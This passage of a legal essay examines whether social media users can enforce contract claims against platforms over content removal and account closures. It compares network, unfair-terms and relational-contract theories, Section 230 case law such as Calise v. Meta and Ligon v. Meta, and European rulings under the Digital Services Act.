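No published reply to Goanta has surfaced. This essay does not cite her response, although she co-edited the book, but the omission may mean little because both pieces first appeared online in 2023. The essay does refine the network idea in a way that bears on her objection, by showing how contract law could recognize differences among users instead of assuming them away. But if someone who sells homemade cookies and someone who only chats with friends have different types of contract with the platform, it becomes harder to say that both contracts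 serve the same goal.

### Limits on what the contract may say

Goanta would rather restrict what platforms can put in their contracts. Her model is the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms, which allows courts to set aside such terms if the consumer had no chance to negotiate them. She credits it with stopping social media platforms from imposing mandatory arbitration on European consumers. A court applying the directive does not need to identify a network or its goal.

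However, the directive protects only consumers, and many of the people in the shop she describes are not consumers. Vanessa Mak, another contributor to *Radical Reforms*, notes that users can invoke it if they live in the EU and act in a non-professional capacity. As social media becomes more of a place of business, fewer of the users who depend on it most will qualify. The work on business users tries to close this gap, and the EU has had a separate regulation for them in force since 2020. Mak adds that a platform can often fix an unclear term by rewriting it clearly, and that American law does little against unfair terms. The last point matters because Elkin-Koren, De Gregorio and Perel wrote mainly about American courts.

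Goanta also supports a duty to explain, which she takes from a 2022 article by Uri Benoliel and Shmuel Becher on contracts that let a company drop a customer without giving reasons. They say the customer's losses include past investment, accumulated benefits, emotional harm and the burden of switching to another service. The company would have to state the facts behind the termination and its exact legal basis, such as the term the customer broke. Goanta suggests that platforms already map this process internally, so the duty would mainly require them to disclose what they know.

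A duty to explain would have helped Jan Lewis, but it would have done little for Mishiyev, because YouTube had told him why it was closing his account. The duty would not make a bad reason unlawful, but it would give a court a stated reason to examine, so it would support a network claim more than replace one.

### A long-term relationship between two parties

Mills, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, gives courts more guidance in his 2024 article. He relies on relational contract theory, which Stewart Macaulay and Ian Macneil developed in the second half of the twentieth century. Macneil's scale runs from the isolated exchange of goods, whose terms the parties can write down in full, to the long relationship. Mills quotes the legal scholar Robert Gordon, who wrote that parties treat contracts of the second kind "more like marriages than like one-night stands". The parties cannot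 spell out such a relationship in advance, so some of their duties grow out of how they deal with each other.

Mills thinks social media contracts belong near the relational end. Users supply data, attention and posts, and the platform supplies moderation and an audience, so neither can produce anything of value alone. The contract also has to change with events. From January 2020 Facebook removed false claims about Covid-19 that could contribute to imminent physical harm, and it updated the list of banned claims on advice from health authorities. Nobody could have written that list into the terms beforehand. By announcing the policy, Facebook changed what users could expect to post and see.

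Because a platform can't promise a perfect result, Mills reads its commitment as a promise of best efforts. The platform must moderate in good faith, on an informed basis and without bias, and balance its own interests against those of users and the public. Under his proposed "platform judgment rule", courts would leave a platform's decisions alone as long as it keeps that commitment. The name echoes the business judgment rule in American corporate law, which protects directors who make informed decisions in good faith. Judges could still examine how a platform designed its moderation system, and they could correct individual errors in extreme cases. Mills would have them prefer equitable remedies, such as an order to act, over damages unless the platform acted in bad faith.

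He agrees with much of the network article. He quotes its description of users as "partners" with the platform to support his claim that the two sides depend on each other, and he credits it with showing that contractual duties come from more than the terms of service. But he describes the relationship as a series of "bilateral transactions". He compares a user who posts to a writer dealing with a publisher, and a user who reads to a supplier of raw materials. In his account, other users help explain why the platform needs each user, but they do not become parties to a common project.

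This means a court does not have to list the network's members or find a goal they all share, both of which Goanta considers impossible. The judge asks only what this platform led this user to expect and whether it made an honest, careful effort to meet that expectation. Mishiyev's allegation of retaliation would at least have been relevant, because bad faith removes the protection, but he might still have lost over the copyright violations.

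A drawback of Mills's rule is that it defers to the platform. If Instagram's software deleted the nude painting by mistake, and Meta had designed and supervised the software with reasonable care, the artist would probably lose. The network reading might serve her better if she could prove a pattern of such mistakes, but under Mills's rule the same pattern could also be evidence that Meta had not been diligent. The relational theory therefore looks like the safer argument for most users. It requires a judge to accept fewer new ideas and still lets the judge consider how a platform treats its users as a group.

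Monteiro's 2026 proposal for "platform federalism" would have communities of users bargain collectively with the platform. A community that negotiates can state its own goal, so a judge would not have to infer one from documents the platform wrote. Somebody would still have to decide who belongs to the community and who may speak for it, so Goanta's doubts about membership apply there too.

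## Whether a network claim can succeed in court

Even if a judge accepts that a platform's users form a network and share a goal, a user who sues in the United States still faces two separate obstacles. Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, can defeat the claim even if the platform broke its contract. And if the contract gives the platform enough discretion, the platform has not breached it. Mishiyev's contract claim failed because of the wording of YouTube's terms, but more recent plaintiffs have lost on both grounds.

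### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed the statute in response to a 1995 New York ruling. Prodigy, an early online service, had removed some offensive messages, and the court held that this made it the publisher of everything it left up, including a libel. A service could avoid that risk by not moderating at all. Congress wanted services to moderate, so it provided that none of them "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplies. A separate provision protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith.

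Federal judges in California usually think the first provision applies when a user complains about the removal of her own post, though this isn't obvious. They reason that publishing includes deciding what to withdraw, and that the user counts as the "someone else" who supplied the post. The trial court applied the provision this way in Bob Lewis's suit against Google, and held that it doesn't require good faith. A user therefore can't avoid the provision by alleging a bad motive, even though motive could be decisive under the network reading.

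### Promises as a separate source of duty

The Ninth Circuit has treated promises differently since *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). A man had posted nude pictures of his former girlfriend, Barnes, in fake Yahoo profiles. A Yahoo executive promised Barnes by phone to see to their removal, but nothing happened. The judges rejected her negligence claim because removing content is something publishers do, but they let her sue over the broken promise because Yahoo's duty on that claim came from the promise itself.

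Judge Ryan Nelson (2024) applied this reasoning to a platform's standard terms in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Anastasia Groschen had bought a toy through a Facebook ad and received something different, and Christopher Calise had paid for a car engine kit that never arrived. They sued Meta over scam advertising, relying on its statement that it would "take appropriate action" against harmful conduct. Nelson asked where each alleged duty came from and what it would require Meta to do. He held that Section 230 barred the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they would have made Meta police other people's ads. It did not bar the claims for breach of contract and of the covenant of good faith, to the extent that Meta had shown an intention to bind itself. Nelson left the trial judge to decide whether the terms contained an enforceable promise.

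Two months later, Judge Eugene Siler (2024), in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Tech., Inc.*, took the same approach to an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. YOLO told new users that it would ban people for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. According to the complaint, it never did either. It had at most ten employees for ten million daily users. The plaintiffs were three children who had been severely harassed and the estate of a fourth, Carson Bride, who died by suicide. Siler let their misrepresentation claims proceed but dismissed their claims that the app was a defective product.

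He also wrote that no "bright-line rule" allows all contract claims, and that the decision did not make every violation of a platform's own terms grounds for a lawsuit. Goldman reports in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up* that YOLO stopped paying its lawyers and defaulted, so it did not go on to contest whether its statements were binding.

In both cases the platform had left harmful material up, whereas Elkin-Koren, De Gregorio and Perel focus on material that platforms take down. In principle this shouldn't matter, since a promise to keep a post online is as much a promise as one to delete it. But platforms have good reason to tell users that they will remove scams and harassment, and much less reason to guarantee that anything will stay up.

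The *Calise* plaintiffs won the next ruling, in September 2025. Judge Jeffrey White held that they had plausibly alleged a breach by claiming that Meta courted scam advertisers and told employees to ignore known scam accounts. He also let the good-faith claim proceed, reasoning that Meta might have violated the covenant even if it did take "appropriate action". He refused to enforce a cap on damages because he considered it unconscionable. That refusal could help other users, since Jan Lewis lost because of a liability clause.

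Goldman objects in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions* that Meta may only have been listing sanctions it was free to impose. He adds that a judge who decides what is "appropriate" is second-guessing editorial decisions. White thought there was room for disagreement about whether the terms and guidelines bind Meta, and in January 2026 he cleared the way for an early appeal on that question, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit* (2026).

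Meta told the Ninth Circuit that its wording was only a "general monitoring policy". Consumer groups replied in Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026) that Meta had written it "will" act and could not later disclaim the plain meaning of its words. The appeal was pending when they filed the brief in August. If the plaintiffs win, it will be easier to argue that community guidelines bind the platform as well as its users.

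Another Ninth Circuit ruling that month may give users some leverage. The judges dismissed early appeals by Meta and TikTok in other litigation because Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", as MLex quotes them in *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A platform that fails to get a claim dismissed will usually have to keep litigating in the trial court, unless it gets special permission to appeal, as Meta did in *Calise*. That makes settlement more attractive to the platform, but it helps only users whose claims survive the first motion.

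### Two suits over closed accounts

On April 28, 2026, two federal trial judges in the Northern District of California dismissed suits over closed accounts. One suit concerned six Instagram accounts linked to the influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate, which Meta had closed for promoting dangerous individuals or organizations or inciting misogyny. The brothers sought more than $50 million and alleged that governments and companies had pressed Meta to marginalize them. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley held that Section 230 protected Meta's "content-based decision", according to IBTimes UK's *Court Junks Andrew Tate's Lawsuit Against Meta* (2026).

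The brothers argued that the statute does not apply to contract claims. Corley rejected this argument because the duty they accused Meta of violating derived from its decision not to publish their content. She also found no promise to warn them before closing the accounts or to let them appeal. In *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits*, Goldman quotes her irritated account of an hour-long hearing during which their lawyer scrolled through documents on his computer without finding such a promise. Corley did not let the brothers amend the complaint.

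Louis Ligon, the plaintiff in the other case, represented himself. He was running as a Republican for the Georgia state senate and paid Meta $653 for six Facebook ads to run in the days before the May 21, 2024 vote. They ran for part of one day. According to his complaint, he received emails about unspecified violations, the appeal links didn't work, and Meta permanently suspended his campaign pages and personal profiles. He said he lost hundreds of photos and his role as administrator of three community groups.

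In *Ligon III v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Robert Illman of the Northern District of California held that Section 230 barred Ligon's contract claim over the removal of his ads, because Ligon did not allege that Meta had made him a specific promise to publish them. Section 230 did not bar his claim about the missing explanation and the broken links, because giving notice and hearing appeals are not necessarily part of publishing. That claim still failed because Meta's advertising rules let it reject any ad "for any reason, in our sole discretion" and guarantee neither detailed reasons nor a successful request for review. Illman gave Ligon thirty days to amend his contract claims but doubted that he could save them.

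Goldman reads *Tate* as applying Section 230 to notice and appeals too, and prefers that result. He considers them inseparable from the decision not to publish something, because a user needs them only after the platform has made that decision. Illman's view seems more convincing, because a platform can explain a removal and still keep the post down, so a duty to explain does not restrict its editorial choice. Illman cited *King v. Facebook*, a 2021 case in which another judge of the same court allowed a claim over an implied promise to explain a suspension.

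The contracts also differed. Facebook's terms, which Illman quotes, say that after disabling an account Meta will "let you know and explain any options you have to request a review", with several exceptions. Instagram's terms refer a user who suspects a mistake to the Help Center. Ligon relied on an implied contract instead of the Facebook clause. A user who invoked that clause might have a better claim than he or the Tates had. But Meta could comply with it without saying which post broke which rule, which is essentially what Jan Lewis had wanted YouTube to tell her.

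### Specific promises and shared expectations

Illman's ruling on the removals is a bigger problem for the network proposal. He asked whether the platform had outwardly shown an intention to make an "enforceable promise". Some other California judges bar every contract claim over removed content, and others allow any contract claim that a user pleads properly. On Illman's approach, a sufficiently specific assurance counts as an enforceable promise even if it concerns removals. His example is *Berenson v. Twitter* (2022), in which Twitter had told a user directly whether his posts complied with its new policies.

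Elkin-Koren and Perel derive a platform's duties largely from what the members of the network expect of one another, so under their theory a user could have a claim even if the platform never told her anything specific. Illman would probably reject such a claim. He relied on the Ninth Circuit's unpublished 2023 decision in *King*, which held that a general promise to use "good faith" or make an "honest" determination was not enough to avoid Section 230. A duty to serve a goal that a judge has inferred from the behavior of millions of users is even vaguer than that kind of promise.

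The artist whose nude painting Instagram deleted would have something more definite to cite, because Meta's policy expressly allows such pictures. But Illman mentions a 2023 ruling against users who complained that Facebook had not followed its written Community Standards. In *Lloyd v. Facebook*, the trial court likewise held that Facebook's "policies" are not inherently contractual promises, as Goldman reports in *Facebook Defeats User's TOS Breach Claim*. In January 2026, another judge of that court dismissed claims by users whose accounts were hacked, again because they had not identified a broken promise in Meta's terms, but he allowed them another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). The artist would probably lose before most of these judges unless the Ninth Circuit sides with the *Calise* plaintiffs.

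Mills argues that Section 230 should not bar contract claims. *Barnes* supports him, since a court that enforces a company's own undertaking is not holding it liable as a publisher. The same reasoning could extend to the network reading if shared expectations are part of the contract, because contract law often enforces unwritten terms and the test in *Barnes* is where a duty comes from. But *King* damages Mills's theory at least as much as it damages the network reading, because a commitment to moderate honestly and in good faith is almost exactly what the Ninth Circuit found too general.

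State judges may be less receptive to Mills's argument than federal ones. Goldman (2024) points out in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* that California's state courts have applied Section 230 to contract claims in many circumstances, including in an appellate opinion issued within days of *Calise*.

Even if Mills is right about the statute, the user still has to overcome the discretion clause. Illman applied the same rule from *Carma* that Alsup had used against Mishiyev, but he also quoted its statement that the "purposes and express terms" of a contract determine how far the covenant of good faith extends. The reference to purposes gives the network reading some support. A judge could use the members' common goal to interpret an unclear clause, or to decide how a platform should use a power that the contract describes only loosely. That goal would not help the user much against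 a clause that permits removal for any reason.

A user would therefore do better to tie the common goal to a particular clause than to present it as an independent duty, though this would be a more modest version of the theory. White's ruling in *Calise* shows how it could work, since he started from an express promise and then asked whether Meta had acted in bad faith. No American court appears to have adopted the network reading in any form. Platforms can also argue that their own First Amendment rights defeat such claims. Meta did so in *Ligon*, but Illman did not need to decide the question.

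### Claims against automated moderation

Ligon tried to avoid Section 230 by arguing that the algorithm behind Meta's enforcement was Meta's own content. Illman replied that software that helps a platform decide what to publish does not create the posts it screens. Under his reasoning, a platform has the same protection whether an employee or a program removed the picture. Ligon had also asked for access to Meta's internal algorithms, but the dismissal prevented him from looking for evidence of how they worked.

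In *Newman v. Google* (2023), Black and Hispanic creators accused YouTube of using software that restricted their videos because of their race. They relied on YouTube's statement that it applies its guidelines "to everyone equally", which is more definite than most of what platforms tell users. Their main evidence was a list comparing some of their restricted videos with unrestricted ones by white creators. Judge Vince Chhabria held that the creators had not adequately alleged a breach. He did not think a small, hand-picked sample could support a conclusion about a system that screens an enormous number of videos, and some of the videos were not really comparable.

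It is hard to fault him on the sample, but YouTube had the data that could have shown whether its software treated the creators differently, and they could not demand it until the court let their complaint proceed. A network claim might well run into the same problem, since the artist with the nude painting could hardly prove a pattern of mistaken removals with a few examples from her friends' accounts.

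### How users have won in Europe

European users have won cases without arguing that their contracts form a network. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided two cases about posts that Facebook had removed as hate speech. The court accepted that Facebook may ban some lawful speech, but required it to explain removals and let users respond. Because Facebook's terms lacked these safeguards, no valid term authorized the removals, and Facebook had to restore the posts. American judges usually dismiss a case when they find no promise to keep a post online, whereas the German judges asked whether Facebook had a valid right to remove the posts.

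The Amsterdam District Court reached a similar result in *Mekić v. X* (2024). X had restricted the visibility of the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher who paid for a premium subscription. The court considered it unfair for X to reserve a right to limit access to its service whenever it liked, so X could not rely on that clause and had breached the contract. Goanta prefers this kind of control over unfair terms to the network reading. Unfair terms control sets aside a clause that gives the platform such discretion, whereas the network reading would try to interpret the clause more narrowly.

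The court also found that X had violated the Digital Services Act, an EU regulation that has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. The act requires platforms to explain their moderation rules in their terms and to apply them with regard to users' fundamental rights. A platform that restricts a post or account must give the user reasons and let them complain free of charge, and it may not leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body, although its decision does not bind the platform. Businesses as well as consumers have these rights, regardless of what the platform promised.

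The act therefore secures much of what platform users most plausibly want in common, but it largely leaves platforms to choose their own rules. For example, a statement of reasons would do little for an artist whose nude was removed from a site that clearly bans all nudity.

Platforms also have to comply. In May 2026 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Meta had deleted many Instagram accounts in recent months, including those of LGBTQIA+ organizations. *Letter to Meta* (2026) says that many account holders received no explanation, and others were told only that they had broken rules on "human exploitation" or "account integrity". Meta never told them which post had broken which rule. Unlike Jan Lewis, European users have a statute that entitles them to an explanation.
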